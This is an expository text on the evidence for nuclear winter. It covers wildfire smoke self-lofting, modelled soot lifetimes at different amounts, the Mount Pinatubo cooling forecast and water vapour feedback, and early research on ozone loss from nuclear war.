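Robock was also a member of Yu's team, and in the University of Colorado's news release he called it "exciting to get confirmation". "Confirmation" is a fair word for what the study showed about the smoke's rise. The forecast depended on sooty smoke climbing well into the stratosphere and staying there for months, and smoke with as little as 2 percent soot did so. NOAA (2019) says in its account of the study that such comparisons help researchers understand how smoke from nuclear explosions would behave.

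The fires tested how high the smoke rises and, less directly, how long it stays aloft. This does not validate nuclear winter theory, because forest smoke cannot show how much soot a burning city would produce, and the plumes were too thin to test whether smoke would cause summer frosts or failed harvests.

The tested range of soot masses and heights is also narrow. The 2017 plume held 0.006 Tg of soot. The 5 Tg assumed for a regional war is some 800 times as much, and the 150 Tg assumed for a very large war is 25,000 times as much. Even if the Australian smoke weighed 1.1 Tg and was 3 percent soot, it would have held only about 0.03 Tg of soot, roughly 1/150 of the amount assumed for a regional war. Models predict that the sootier smoke of burning cities would rise to 50 kilometres or more, far higher than either plume was observed to rise.

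Yu and colleagues rightly reply that the 2017 plume lofted itself with about an eighth of the soot expected from a single burning city, since nuclear winter studies typically assume about 0.05 Tg for each weapon. One city's smoke could therefore be enough for self-lofting, provided it starts high enough. In Livermore's simulated city fires, that starting height depended on the disputed fuel load. The Kuwait fires released about as much soot every two days as the 2017 plume contained, but the aircraft never found any of it above 6 kilometres.

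## Does smoke behave the same way in much larger amounts?

The stratospheric smoke of 2017 had a lifetime of about 150 days. If 5 Tg of soot disappeared at that rate, 9 percent would be left after a year. Climate models usually give 5 Tg a lifetime of several years. With a lifetime of 6 years, 85 percent would be left after a year. Part of the difference arises because the 2017 smoke was mostly organic carbon, which breaks down in the stratosphere. The amount of soot also matters, because more soot can lift itself higher, and smoke that rises higher usually lasts longer.

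### How amount affects lifetime

Self-lofting is stronger in denser smoke, because more soot in each cubic metre makes the air hotter. Hotter air rises faster, so more of the smoke leaves the troposphere before rain can remove it. Once in the stratosphere, the smoke travels with air that slowly rises in the tropics and sinks towards the poles. The National Academies committee puts the typical age of stratospheric air, the time since it left the troposphere, at 3 to 5 years. Lofting carries smoke to heights where the air is older still. The soot keeps absorbing sunlight there, and the heat keeps it from sinking.

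Several processes weaken this loop. As the air warms, it radiates more heat, so the heating soon slows. Yook, Stone and colleagues, in *Northern Hemisphere Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection* (2026), simulated 5 Tg of soot and 1.7 Tg of organic carbon over India and Pakistan. The smoke heated the tropical stratosphere by about 3 °C a day in the first week but by less than 1 °C a day within a month. In a very large cloud, the upper soot also shades the soot below, which absorbs less light and rises less.

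Dense smoke also clumps. Particles that collide tend to stick together, and in the simplest case their number n per cubic centimetre falls at the rate

dn/dt = −½ K n²

where K describes how readily two particles meet. Starting from n₀, the number halves after a time 2 / (K n₀), so smoke that is twice as dense clumps in half the time. Larger particles fall faster. In calm air at ground level, a sphere 0.1 micrometres across falls about 8 centimetres a day, and one ten times as wide falls 3 metres. Both fall faster in the thin air of the upper stratosphere.

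Volcanic particles hardly loft themselves, so they show the effect of clumping alone. Coupe and colleagues cite simulations in which larger eruptions produce larger particles with shorter lifetimes. A larger amount of soot could have a longer or shorter lifetime, depending on whether lofting or clumping has the stronger effect. The 2017 plume contained too little soot to show which would be stronger after a war.

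### From 1 to 12 Tg

Stenke, Hoyle and colleagues (2013), in *Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict*, ran one climate model with five amounts of soot between 1 and 12 Tg, each released over India and Pakistan. Rain removed 27 to 33 percent of the soot in the first four days. The rest had a lifetime of 2.8 years in the 1 Tg case and 5.1 years in the 12 Tg case. At those rates, about 3 percent of the remaining soot would be aloft after ten years in the smallest case and 14 percent in the largest. Applying the smallest case's lifetime to the largest would therefore underestimate the soot left after ten years by a factor of five.

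In this model, surface cooling was roughly proportional to the amount of soot aloft, but the amount aloft did not scale simply with the amount emitted. The cooling peaked at 1.0 to 1.5 °C with 5 Tg and was only about 0.2 °C with 1 Tg, too little to distinguish from natural variation.

Stenke and colleagues left clumping out of their simulations. They argued that soot clumps into chains, which fall about as fast as single particles. However, the National Academies committee cites measurements in which such clumps generally fell much faster than calculated for solid spheres. Stenke and colleagues also argued that the soot would be too sparse to clump, at about 0.1 particles per cubic centimetre. That number looks far too low. If 5 Tg of soot were spread evenly around the globe in a layer 30 kilometres deep, as spheres 100 nanometres across (the size in most of these simulations), each cubic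 centimetre would contain several hundred.

A little clumping might not matter much, because doubling the particles' diameter to 200 nanometres only slightly shortened their time in the air. But a model without clumping omits an important reason why more soot should not last longer, while including the main reason why it should. Stenke and colleagues also ran each case only once.

The trend may reverse at much larger amounts. In the 2007 simulations by Robock and others, 5 Tg of soot over India and Pakistan had a lifetime of 6 years, but 150 Tg over the United States and Russia had a lifetime of only 4.6 years. That model had no clumping either. Stenke and colleagues point to shading in the 150 Tg case, where soot higher up blocked the light and limited the rise of the soot below. The difference in lifetime may not be due to the amount alone, because the soot also started at different latitudes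 and the modellers gave it weaker absorption in the larger case. Still, the result is a reason not to extrapolate the increase in lifetime from 1 to 12 Tg linearly to much larger amounts.

### Doubling the soot in a Canadian model

Few researchers have simulated amounts between these extremes. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues reported simulations with 12, 16, 20 and 24 Tg of soot in a December 2025 preprint, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*. They used the Canadian Earth System Model, which climate scientists have mostly used to study global warming. They released the soot over the United States and Russia in the first week of January, at heights of roughly 9 to 14 kilometres, and followed it for 20 years. They ran the 20 Tg case 15 times and the other cases three times each.

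| | 12 Tg | 24 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| Peak amount above about 15 km | 2.0 Tg | 5.2 Tg |
| Lifetime above about 15 km | 3.3 years | 3.5–3.7 years |
| Global temperature, first January–February | −0.39 °C | −0.60 °C |
| Global temperature, first June–August | +0.36 °C | −0.10 °C |
| Global temperature, years 6–15 | −0.17 °C | −0.62 °C |
| Cooling per Tg released, years 6–15 | 0.014 °C | 0.026 °C |

Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg made the long-run cooling 3.6 times as large. Scaling in proportion to the soot would have predicted 0.34 °C for 24 Tg, little more than half of the modelled cooling. Most of the difference comes from self-lofting. The peak amount of soot above 15 kilometres was 2.6 times as large, and this soot also decayed a little more slowly. If it decayed exponentially after the peak, there would be a little over three times as much of it in years 6 to 15, which is close to the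 3.6-fold increase in cooling.

Most of the soot never got that high. Below 15 kilometres its lifetime was about three months, and more than two thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than one third in earlier studies of 5 Tg and 150 Tg. Cheung and colleagues suggest that their soot was spread too thinly to rise well. They released more than twice as much as in the 5 Tg studies, but over two very large countries rather than India and Pakistan, and in January, when the northern sun is weak. If they are right, the total mass of soot is a poor guide to how high it will rise unless the area and season are also known.

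The treatment of rain could also explain part of the loss. In the Canadian model, soot took up water from the start, so clouds and rain could begin to remove it at once. In the 2007 simulations, rain could not remove any soot for the first 24 hours. Neither assumption has support from measurements of city smoke.

The preprint's most surprising result is the warm first summer. In the 12 Tg case, the surface received 13 watts per square metre less sunlight on average, yet it was warmer than normal. Cheung and colleagues attribute this partly to the heated air above, which sent an extra 6 watts per square metre of infrared down to the surface. The heating also made the air more stable, so rising air and evaporation carried less heat away from the ground. In the 20 Tg case, the land around Tibet was up to 3 to 5 °C warmer than normal, and parts of western North America were 2 to 3 °C warmer.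 Rainfall stayed below normal, so a warm summer would not mean a good harvest.

When Cheung and colleagues tried more than about 40 Tg of smoke, the model became unstable. The instability is a limit of the software and isn't evidence about the atmosphere, but it means we cannot use this model to check the 150 Tg forecasts.

### What the reviewers doubted

Two reviewers commented publicly on *Unexpected land-surface warming*. One, Robock, whose own simulations keep soot aloft for longer, asked for major revisions in December 2025. He asked why the soot lifetime was so short when earlier work had found 5 to 7 years. He also questioned whether the summer warming was physically realistic, since the preprint did not show how the clouds changed. An earlier study of a volcanic eruption had attributed a similar summer warming to a weaker monsoon with fewer clouds. Finally, he regretted that the team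 had not used the soot amounts Toon and others had already simulated (5, 15, 27 and 37 Tg), which would have allowed a direct comparison.

The anonymous second reviewer wrote in February 2026 that three runs were enough to estimate the amount of soot in the atmosphere but not to show that temperature responds out of proportion to it. Weather varies from run to run, and with so few runs it is hard to tell by how much. For the same variation between runs, the standard formula gives a 95 percent interval about four and a half times as wide with three runs as with 15. Yook and colleagues used 16 runs per case, though theirs lasted only four months.

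This objection affects some findings more than others. The reviewer accepted the kind of evidence behind the rise from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg, the result that matters most for the loop. The regional summer warming also appears in the 20 Tg case, which has 15 runs, so it is unlikely to be chance within this model. The claim that the warming fades as the soot increases is much weaker because it depends on the cases with three runs each.

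The reviewer also doubted the explanation for the warming, because the surface lost at least twice as much energy from reduced sunlight as it gained from infrared radiation. Something else had to make up the difference. The reviewer suspected that the winds had shifted or that the soot had disturbed the model's natural swings.

In replies posted on 30 April 2026, the team told Robock that clouds were not the main cause of the warming, because the regions that warmed have few clouds, and cloud cover in northern Africa increased. Infrared radiation from clear skies peaked in the same summer, and the air over those regions held more water vapour, which sends down more infrared. This evidence makes the explanation more credible, but it does not show that other climate models would also produce a warm summer.

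The team answered that its soot lifetime of 3 to 4 years was at the short end of the 2 to 8 years found in earlier studies, as one might expect from a model with a low top. That is a fair answer for the soot that rose above 15 kilometres, but in the 12 Tg case this was at most a sixth of the soot released. More than two thirds of all the soot was gone within a year, so the lifetime of the whole amount, counted from the release, was less than a year. This leaves Robock's question partly open.

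The team also acknowledged that nobody had used this model to simulate how the particles from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption spread and fell. Researchers had only entered the dimming into the model and studied how the climate responded, so the part of the model that produced the short lifetime had not been tested against the eruption. The team promised to add the new analysis of clouds and water vapour to the paper, but the publisher had listed no final version by October 2026.

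### Organic carbon and slower fires

All these war simulations except Yook's used pure soot. In *Climate effects of a hypothetical regional nuclear war*, Pausata, Lindvall and colleagues (2016) added 15 or 45 Tg of organic matter to 5 Tg of soot and let the particles grow. They simulated fires that emitted smoke for one day, one week or one month.

The organic matter made the first year colder and drier because the extra smoke blocked more light. When the emissions lasted a day or a week, the organic matter also made the particles larger, so they fell out sooner, and the later effects may be milder than with pure soot. Testing only the first year would therefore suggest that organic matter makes a nuclear winter worse, although results from later years might suggest the opposite.

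Spreading the same total soot emissions over a month substantially reduced the cooling. This fits the loop, since smoke that arrives slowly is thinner at any one time and heats the air around it less. The source term therefore has to include how fast the soot arrives.

The effect of the smoke's composition also depends on how long the emissions last. Pausata and colleagues reported that organic matter made the particles larger when emissions were short, but did not report the same effect for month-long emissions. Someone who tested organic matter only with slow emissions could miss the clumping that matters after a sudden war.

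### How high can the model's smoke rise?

Simulated smoke cannot rise above the top of the model's atmosphere, and the height of that top differs between models. Pausata's model had 26 layers and ended at a pressure of 3 hectopascals (hPa), roughly 40 kilometres up. Coupe and colleagues suspect that this may have limited how high the smoke rose, and therefore how long it stayed in the atmosphere. The Canadian model ends at about 1 hPa, or 48 kilometres.

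Simulations with higher model tops suggest that this matters. In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) used a taller model to simulate wars, including a 16 Tg case over the United States and Russia. This conference abstract shares several authors with the Canadian preprint. Smoke rose as far as the lower mesosphere, the layer that begins above the stratosphere at about 50 kilometres, and stayed aloft for more than four years. The Canadian model doesn't include air at that height, so its smoke can't rise that far.

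The thickness of the model's layers also matters. A model treats the smoke in each grid box as evenly mixed. If a thin, dense layer of smoke enters a box 2 kilometres deep, the model dilutes it at once, and the diluted smoke heats the air less strongly. This error feeds into the loop and can change how high the smoke rises. Thick layers can also have the opposite effect and carry a little smoke upwards too quickly, because smoke that enters the bottom of a box is immediately spread to its top.

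| Simulation | Soot released | Layers and model top | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and others, 2007 | 5 Tg | 23 layers, 80 km | 6 years |
| Robock and others, 2007 | 150 Tg | 23 layers, 80 km | 4.6 years |
| Stenke and colleagues | 1–12 Tg | 39 layers, 80 km | 2.8–5.1 years |
| Mills and colleagues | 5 Tg | 66 layers, 140 km | 8.7 years |
| Cheung and colleagues | 12–24 Tg | 49 layers, 48 km | 3.3–3.7 years (above 15 km) |

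Mills and colleagues (2014) used the tallest model and found the longest smoke lifetime, in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*. But height cannot explain all the differences. Stenke and colleagues' model is as tall as the 2007 model but gives shorter lifetimes, which they attribute to faster circulation in its stratosphere.

Scientists can test the circulation separately by using measurements of long-lived gases such as sulfur hexafluoride to estimate the age of the air, then comparing it with the age in a model. By this test, the family of models that Mills and colleagues used replaces stratospheric air too quickly in many regions, which would make its soot lifetimes too short. However, Mills and colleagues kept particle size fixed, which may have made the lifetime too long. The measurements also come from a normal stratosphere.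 In simulations by Stenke and colleagues, 5 Tg of soot at first heated the air above about 45 kilometres by 70 to 100 °C, which is enough to change the circulation.

None of the simulations in the table let soot particles clump. Coupe and colleagues added clumping to the model that Mills's team had used, and at 150 Tg their soot disappeared faster than in the 2007 simulation. Cheung and colleagues plan to use a newer version of the Canadian model in which particles can grow. If they repeat the 12 and 24 Tg cases with it, they can find out whether the larger amount still lasts longer when particles can clump.

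## What did the forecast of cooling after Mount Pinatubo test?

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 gave researchers a rare chance to test the link from particles in the stratosphere to cooling at the surface. The eruption put 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, according to *FIRE and MUD*, a US Geological Survey volume about it. The gas formed a haze of sulphuric acid droplets that spread around the globe and reflected sunlight back to space. James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies used a climate model to forecast the cooling, and they published the forecast before most of the cooling had happened.

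### A forecast with dates

Hansen's group had no full survey of the haze, so they used early data presented at a meeting in Washington in September 1991. They estimated from these data that the haze would disturb the Earth's energy balance about 1.7 times as much as the haze from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. They took the droplet sizes from measurements made at a single place after El Chichón. They fed these estimates into a model they had already used to forecast greenhouse warming.

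Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, forecast "a dramatic but temporary break in recent global warming trends". They expected the cooling to begin late in 1991 and peak at about half a degree late in 1992, with record warmth returning later in the decade. They added that an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and also warms the globe, seemed to be developing and might delay the coolest point until 1993.

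The forecast gave an amount and dates, so observations could clearly prove it wrong. In June 1992, before the result was known, The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* quoted Hansen calling the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate.

The model was crude, with grid boxes that each covered 8 degrees of latitude and 10 of longitude, or roughly 900 by 1,100 kilometres at the Equator. Its atmosphere had nine layers, only one or two of them in the stratosphere, where the haze was. Ocean currents carried a fixed amount of heat, so the simulated eruption could not affect El Niño or how deeply the sea mixed. But the model treated radiation in detail, which matters most for a forecast of this kind.

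### How well did it do?

Hansen's group evaluated its own forecast. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, including Hansen, 1996) found "good semi-quantitative agreement" between the model and the measurements. The table also draws on Zimmer (1994), who reviewed the forecast in the magazine *Discover* after two years, and *Global surface air temperature in 1995* (Hansen, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), which checked the recovery.

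| Forecast or simulation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Surface cools by about 0.5 °C | Cooled by up to 0.5 °C, on average somewhat less than in the model |
| Coolest late in 1992 | Coolest from September to November 1992 |
| Cool summers in the interiors of continents | Cool summers in 1992 and 1993 |
| Cold first months of 1992 and 1993 | About 0.4 °C warmer than in the model |
| Stratosphere warms by a few degrees, then soon recovers | Warmed by a few degrees, but for much longer |
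| Record warmth again in the later 1990s | 1995 about as warm as 1990, the previous record |

A NASA notice on SpaceNews later claimed that the agency's modellers had "precisely predicted" the cooling, which is less accurate than the team's own wording. In the first three months of 1992 and of 1993, the model was wrong by nearly as much as the whole predicted effect. Asia and North America were warmer than expected, and Sato and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was El Niño, chance, or winds altered by the warm stratosphere.

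The group found out why the model's stratosphere recovered too soon. They had assumed that the droplets would shrink during the first six months, as they had after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's grew for about a year. Large droplets absorb infrared radiation, so they kept the real stratosphere warm. They also trap some of the heat rising from the surface, so the haze's net cooling effect peaked at about 3.5 watts per square metre instead of the 4 the group had assumed.

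The group's guess of the haze's optical depth was very good, but its energy budget did not match the satellite record. Between 40° north and 40° south, the model lost 4.1 watt-years per square metre from June 1991 to the end of 1992, while the satellite instruments showed a loss of only 2.1. (A watt-year is one watt sustained for a year.) If the satellite figure was right, the model lost about twice as much energy as the Earth but cooled only somewhat more, so another error must have offset part of the extra cooling. Better data on the droplets and a newer model reduced the calculated loss to 3.4, still above the satellite figure. But Sato and colleagues did not know how accurate the satellite figure was, so they could not establish that errors had cancelled.

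### Five eruptions instead of one

Sato and colleagues also averaged the temperatures after the five eruptions since about 1880 that had produced the thickest haze: Krakatau (1883), Santa Maria (1902), Agung (1963), El Chichón and Pinatubo. The average cooling peaked at about 0.25 ± 0.1 °C. Climate models typically gave about 0.5 °C for haze of this thickness, so they seem to have overestimated volcanic cooling about twofold.

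This comparison is rough. Measuring from a period other than the year before each eruption changes the result by 0.05 to 0.1 °C. Averaging five curves also gives a shallower low point than the typical single curve has if the lows come at different times. The early records are also poor. *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE*, a later study with a newer model from Hansen's institute, found the station data after Krakatau consistent with its simulated cooling, but put the error of a single season's global average in the 1880s at 0.15 °C.

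Still, the comparison makes the Pinatubo result look less typical. If Pinatubo contributed close to 0.5 °C to the average, the other four contributed only about 0.2 °C each. Thinner haze explains part of the difference, since the haze from three of the four had about two-thirds the optical depth of Pinatubo's. Sato and colleagues suggested that models and measurements may also have differed because the ocean buffered the cooling more than the models allowed, or because the eruptions disturbed the energy balance less than modellers assumed. They thought it unlikely that the models were too sensitive.

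If nuclear winter models had a similar error, a forecast cooling of 1 °C after a regional war would turn out to be about half a degree. But an error caused by the properties of volcanic haze might not recur with soot, and the ocean would have less influence on the first summer in the middle of a continent.

### El Niño and the missing control

No one could observe 1992 without the eruption, so it is hard to say exactly how much of that year's weather the volcano caused. Penn State's *Validating Climate Models*, a page from a university course, attributes the model's excess cooling to an El Niño in 1991–93 that it says nobody could have foreseen. Such events warm the globe by 0.1 to 0.2 °C, which is large compared with half a degree of cooling. This explanation is only partly right, because Hansen's group mentioned the developing El Niño in the forecast but could not know how long it would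 last.

El Niño probably had little effect on the score, because it began before the eruption and had already raised the starting temperature. In *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002), Soden, Wetherald and colleagues used a satellite record with El Niño removed. The average cooling from June 1991 to the end of 1995 was 0.33 °C in that record, only slightly more than the 0.30 °C with El Niño included.

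Modellers can simulate the missing control. *Entropy-based feature selection for capturing impacts in Earth system models* (2024) describes pairs of runs that are identical until 15 June 1991, when the volcano erupts in only one run of each pair. The runs start from the actual state of El Niño and the tropical stratospheric winds at the time. In a related study, *Conditional pathways-based climate attribution* (2024), the simulated global averages were back in their normal range about three years after the eruption. Such pairs clearly show the eruption's effect in the model, but there are no observations of 1992 without the eruption to compare with the simulated control.

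Later analyses of the temperature record agree that the globe cooled, but their figures differ because they measure the cooling differently. *Tracing the impacts of Mount Pinatubo eruption on regional climate* (2024) measures only the sudden shift in temperature, an average global drop of 0.19 °C. Earlier work averaged the cooling over two years, between 1991 and 1993, and found a drop of 0.4 °C.

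### A test of the water-vapour feedback

Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, and colder air holds less of it. When haze cools the air, the air dries, traps less heat and cools further. Climate models contain this feedback, but in 2002 its strength was still in dispute.

Soden and colleagues used Pinatubo to test water vapour feedback. They simulated the five years from January 1991 with a climate model, three times with the measured haze and three times without it. Then they repeated all six runs with a version of the model in which changes in water vapour had no effect on infrared radiation.

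| | Average cooling, June 1991 to December 1995 |
|---|---|
| Model with the feedback | 0.31 °C |
| Model without the feedback | 0.19 °C |
| Satellite record | 0.30 °C |
| Satellite record with El Niño removed | 0.33 °C |

This is a factor separation that can be checked against a measurement. Neither version cools without haze, so two of the four terms are zero, and the interaction between the haze and the feedback is 0.31 − 0.19 = 0.12 °C of extra cooling. Separate tests of how droplets scatter light and how vapour absorbs infrared could both succeed without revealing this amount, which only an event that cooled the whole atmosphere could test.

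Soden and colleagues also checked water vapour itself, because even if the model matched the observed temperature, something else might have supplied the missing 0.12 °C. Clouds are the obvious candidate, and the model held them fixed, so it could not show what changing clouds would do. Satellite measurements showed that total water vapour fell by about 3 percent, as in the model. Vapour high in the troposphere most affects how much heat escapes to space, but it is hard to measure, so they compared infrared brightness directly. They found that without drying at that height, the brightness temperature would have fallen by about 0.8 °C, more than twice the observed drop.

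These checks make the study stronger evidence about this feedback than the 1992 forecast was, even though the researchers already knew how much the globe had cooled. The loss of absorbed sunlight in their model also matched the satellite record closely, unlike the loss in the 1992 model. Del Genio (2002) concluded in a commentary on the study, *The dust settles on water vapor feedback*, that greenhouse warming should produce a substantial feedback too.

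Two of the four authors, Stenchikov and Robock, later simulated nuclear winter, where the same water vapour feedback would operate under far more extreme conditions. After Pinatubo, the air lost about 6 percent of its vapour for each degree of cooling. If that rate held for a cooling of 10 °C, the air would lose nearly half its vapour. But the regions that warmed in the first summer of the Canadian soot simulations had more water vapour. The feedback that amplified the cooling after Pinatubo could therefore work in the opposite direction in some places after a war.

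### Which links did Pinatubo test?

The forecast covered only a short part of a chain like that of nuclear winter.

| Link | Pinatubo forecast | Nuclear winter forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Material released | Inferred from early measurements | Calculated from assumed targets, fuel and soot yields |
| Rise to the stratosphere | Already complete | Depends on the fire, the weather and self-lofting |
| Time aloft | Assumed | Calculated |
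| Effect on sunlight | Droplets reflect it | Soot absorbs it |
| Surface temperature | Predicted and compared with measurements | Predicted |
| Harvests and hunger | Left out | Predicted from the climate results |

The haze was already in the stratosphere when Hansen's group started work, so they did not have to predict how high it would rise, which Sagan had misjudged for the Kuwait smoke. They also began with an estimate of the haze's optical depth, so they did not have to calculate how much light the droplets formed from the volcano's gas would block.

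That step is still difficult. *Volcano–climate interactions*, a review article, describes an exercise in which several models simulated a Tambora-sized eruption, each starting with 60 Tg of sulphur dioxide. The models produced similar peak amounts of sulphate, but their optical depths differed by up to a factor of two, mainly because they calculated different droplet sizes. A forecaster who knew only the mass of Pinatubo's gas could have made a much worse forecast with the same climate model. Nuclear winter modellers face a harder problem because they have no measured mass either.

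An equally important difference is that volcanic haze reflects sunlight back to space, while soot absorbs it and heats the upper air. Pinatubo warmed the stratosphere by only a few degrees, far less than soot does in simulations of a regional war. The 1992 forecast was least accurate about how long the stratosphere stayed warm and about the northern winters, which a warm stratosphere may affect by changing the winds. Those results are more relevant to soot than the forecast's famous result for average global temperature.

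Models can also respond differently to different kinds of disturbance. In *GCM simulations*, Pollack, Rind and colleagues compared a volcanic haze with two other disturbances in a global climate model. The atmosphere's transport of heat between latitudes amplified the change at high latitudes in the volcanic case but weakened it in the other two. Passing a test for sulphate therefore doesn't show that a model would pass one for soot.

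### A small, short disturbance

*Reconciling Estimates of Ocean Heating and Earth's Radiation Budget* describes a record in which Pinatubo caused the largest disturbance of the Earth's energy balance between 1985 and 2012. At the peak of the disturbance, the planet was losing about 3 watts per square metre. In the Canadian simulation with 12 Tg of soot, the surface received 13 watts per square metre less sunlight. For 150 Tg, modellers predict global cooling of more than 8 °C, about 16 times what Pinatubo caused.

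The short duration matters as well. A simple energy balance shows why:

C × dT/dt + T/λ = Q

T is the change in global temperature, and Q is the disturbance in watts per square metre. C is the heat capacity, which comes mostly from the ocean, and λ is the climate's sensitivity, the eventual temperature change per unit of Q. If Q lasts long enough, T settles at λ × Q. If Q is brief, the haze clears before the ocean cools much, so T depends more on C than on λ.

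Robock (2005), in *Comment on "Climate forcing by the volcanic eruption of Mount Pinatubo"*, disputed a low estimate of λ drawn from the eruption. Two physicists, Douglass and Knox, had put it at only 0.15 °C per watt, about a fifth of the usual estimate. With the observed peak disturbance of about −3 watts, that gives an eventual cooling of 0.45 °C, the same as the peak cooling they took from the record. Their value would therefore mean that the climate had responded fully almost at once. Robock objected that they had ignored the exchange of heat with the deep ocean. He estimated that the peak cooling was about 30 percent of the full response, so the same haze would eventually have cooled the globe about three times as much if it had stayed permanently.

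Robock also cited work by Wigley and others in which the peak cooling after an eruption was proportional to the climate's sensitivity raised to the power 0.2, so doubling the sensitivity raises the peak by only about 15 percent. For Pinatubo that difference is less than 0.1 °C, too little to distinguish reliably from the effect of an El Niño. A model with twice the correct sensitivity could therefore have passed the 1992 test. Its predictions would be much less accurate for a war in which soot stayed in the atmosphere for years, because the climate would have time to come much closer to its full response.

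Very simple models can also match the record. *Application of a dynamical two-box surface-atmosphere model to the Mount Pinatubo cooling* (2008) represented the Earth as one layer of air above one surface and got results consistent with satellite data. A match with Pinatubo's global temperatures is therefore weak evidence that a more elaborate model represents winds, rain or regional frosts correctly.

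### How much should the success count?

The *Science* news item *Pinatubo global cooling on target* said the 1992 temperatures validated "at least one component" of the greenhouse models. "Confirmed" would have been a better word, but limiting the claim to one component was right. The temperatures confirmed that a known, modest loss of sunlight cools the globe by roughly the amount that climate models calculate. The forecast of nuclear winter depends on this, so it would have been in serious doubt if the globe had not cooled at all after Pinatubo and El Niño could not explain why.

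How much the successful forecast should raise confidence depends on the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that models correctly calculate the cooling from a modest loss of sunlight. If the models would match the cooling after Pinatubo 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, the match raises its probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. The match is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the models correctly calculate the cooling from 150 Tg of soot. Even if that claim is false because the models are wrong about hot soot, its effect on the winds or extreme cold, they might still match Pinatubo perhaps 70 percent of the time. The match would then raise the broader claim's probability from 50 percent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent.

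A second forecast would help, but there has been no suitable eruption since. The Hunga volcano in the South Pacific erupted violently in January 2022, but *The January 2022 Hunga eruption cooled the southern hemisphere* estimates a cooling of only about 0.1 °C, which would be difficult to detect against natural variability. Modellers have often simulated Pinatubo again with better models, but they now know how much it cooled the climate and can adjust a model until it fits. The 1992 forecast was made before the result was known, so it is stronger evidence than a closer match produced afterwards.

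## How did ozone loss from smoke come to be recognised?

Soot that heats the stratosphere would also damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists worried that a nuclear war would damage this layer years before they worried about nuclear winter, but they expected gases from the bombs' fireballs to cause the damage. In 2008, researchers first simulated how heating by smoke would affect ozone over several years.

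### Ozone before smoke

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃). It forms when ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) and the loose atoms attach themselves to other oxygen molecules. Other reactions constantly destroy it, so the amount in the air depends on the balance between the two. In the early 1970s, studies of planned supersonic aircraft drew attention to one pair of destructive reactions, which starts with nitric oxide (NO):

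NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The two reactions regenerate the nitric oxide, so a little of it can destroy a lot of ozone. *Nuclear and Post-Nuclear Chemical Pollutants and Perturbations* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) gives a ratio of roughly 500 to 1,400 molecules of ozone for every molecule of nitrogen oxide in the stratosphere. Even so, in the models of the time, these reactions were the most important cause of natural ozone loss.

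Nuclear fireballs also make nitric oxide, about 5,000 tonnes for each megaton of explosive power. Nitrogen and oxygen combine in the extreme heat, and the air then cools too fast for all of the new gas to break up. The National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, published in 1975, examined how a 10,000-megaton war would affect countries far from the explosions. According to a government summary reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, the nitric oxide could destroy 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere, and skin cancer could increase by 3 to 30 percent for 40 years.

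According to the summary, explosions at ground level would also throw up about twice as much rock and soil as Krakatau did in 1883. But no eruption had led to a worldwide catastrophe, so the summary concludes that dust alone probably wouldn't change the climate much. It doesn't mention smoke as a threat to either the climate or ozone.

Over the next decade, the danger to ozone seemed to shrink. Pittock and colleagues compared three scenarios for a war between the superpowers, using a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air.

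| Scenario | Weapons | Largest ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knox (1983) | Include several of 20 megatons | 44% |
| National Research Council (1985) | 6,500 megatons, none above 1.5 | 17% |
| Crutzen and Birks (1982) | 5,740 megatons, mostly small weapons | 4% |

The size of the individual weapons mattered more than their total power, because only a large fireball rises high enough for its nitric oxide to destroy ozone. In this model, extra nitric oxide below about 17 kilometres slightly increased ozone. Both superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with smaller ones, so a future war seemed likely to do less harm to the ozone layer. But all three calculations assumed the air contained no smoke.

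### What the 1980s knew

Crutzen, who first drew attention to smoke from a nuclear war, was an expert on ozone and had published work on nitrogen oxides and ozone in 1970. After he and Birks pointed to the fires, most of the debate turned to darkness and cold, but some people did consider what smoke might do to ozone.

Pittock and colleagues described most of the mechanism in 1986. They expected rising smoke to carry ozone-destroying gases upwards and push ozone-rich air up and towards the Equator. Smoke could warm the stratosphere by 20 to 50 °C or more, which would change the speed of chemical reactions. The smoke would also block some of the short-wave ultraviolet light that makes new ozone, and could keep gases in the stratosphere for longer.

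To isolate the effect of warming, they put an earlier estimate of it into a chemistry calculation and left everything else unchanged. The calculated ozone loss was 18 percent, about as much as the fireballs of a 6,500-megaton war would cause. They warned that calculations that left out smoke probably did not represent conditions after a war, and that larger and longer-lasting losses now seemed possible. But they concluded that the combined effects "cannot be accurately quantified".

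Ozone loss was difficult to model because the processes involved act on one another and would have to be calculated together. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone changes the temperature. The temperature affects the winds, which move both smoke and ozone, and the smoke changes the temperature again. In 1990 Kao and colleagues combined the heating with nitrogen oxides from the fireballs and found a 15 percent ozone loss, but their simulation covered only 20 days.

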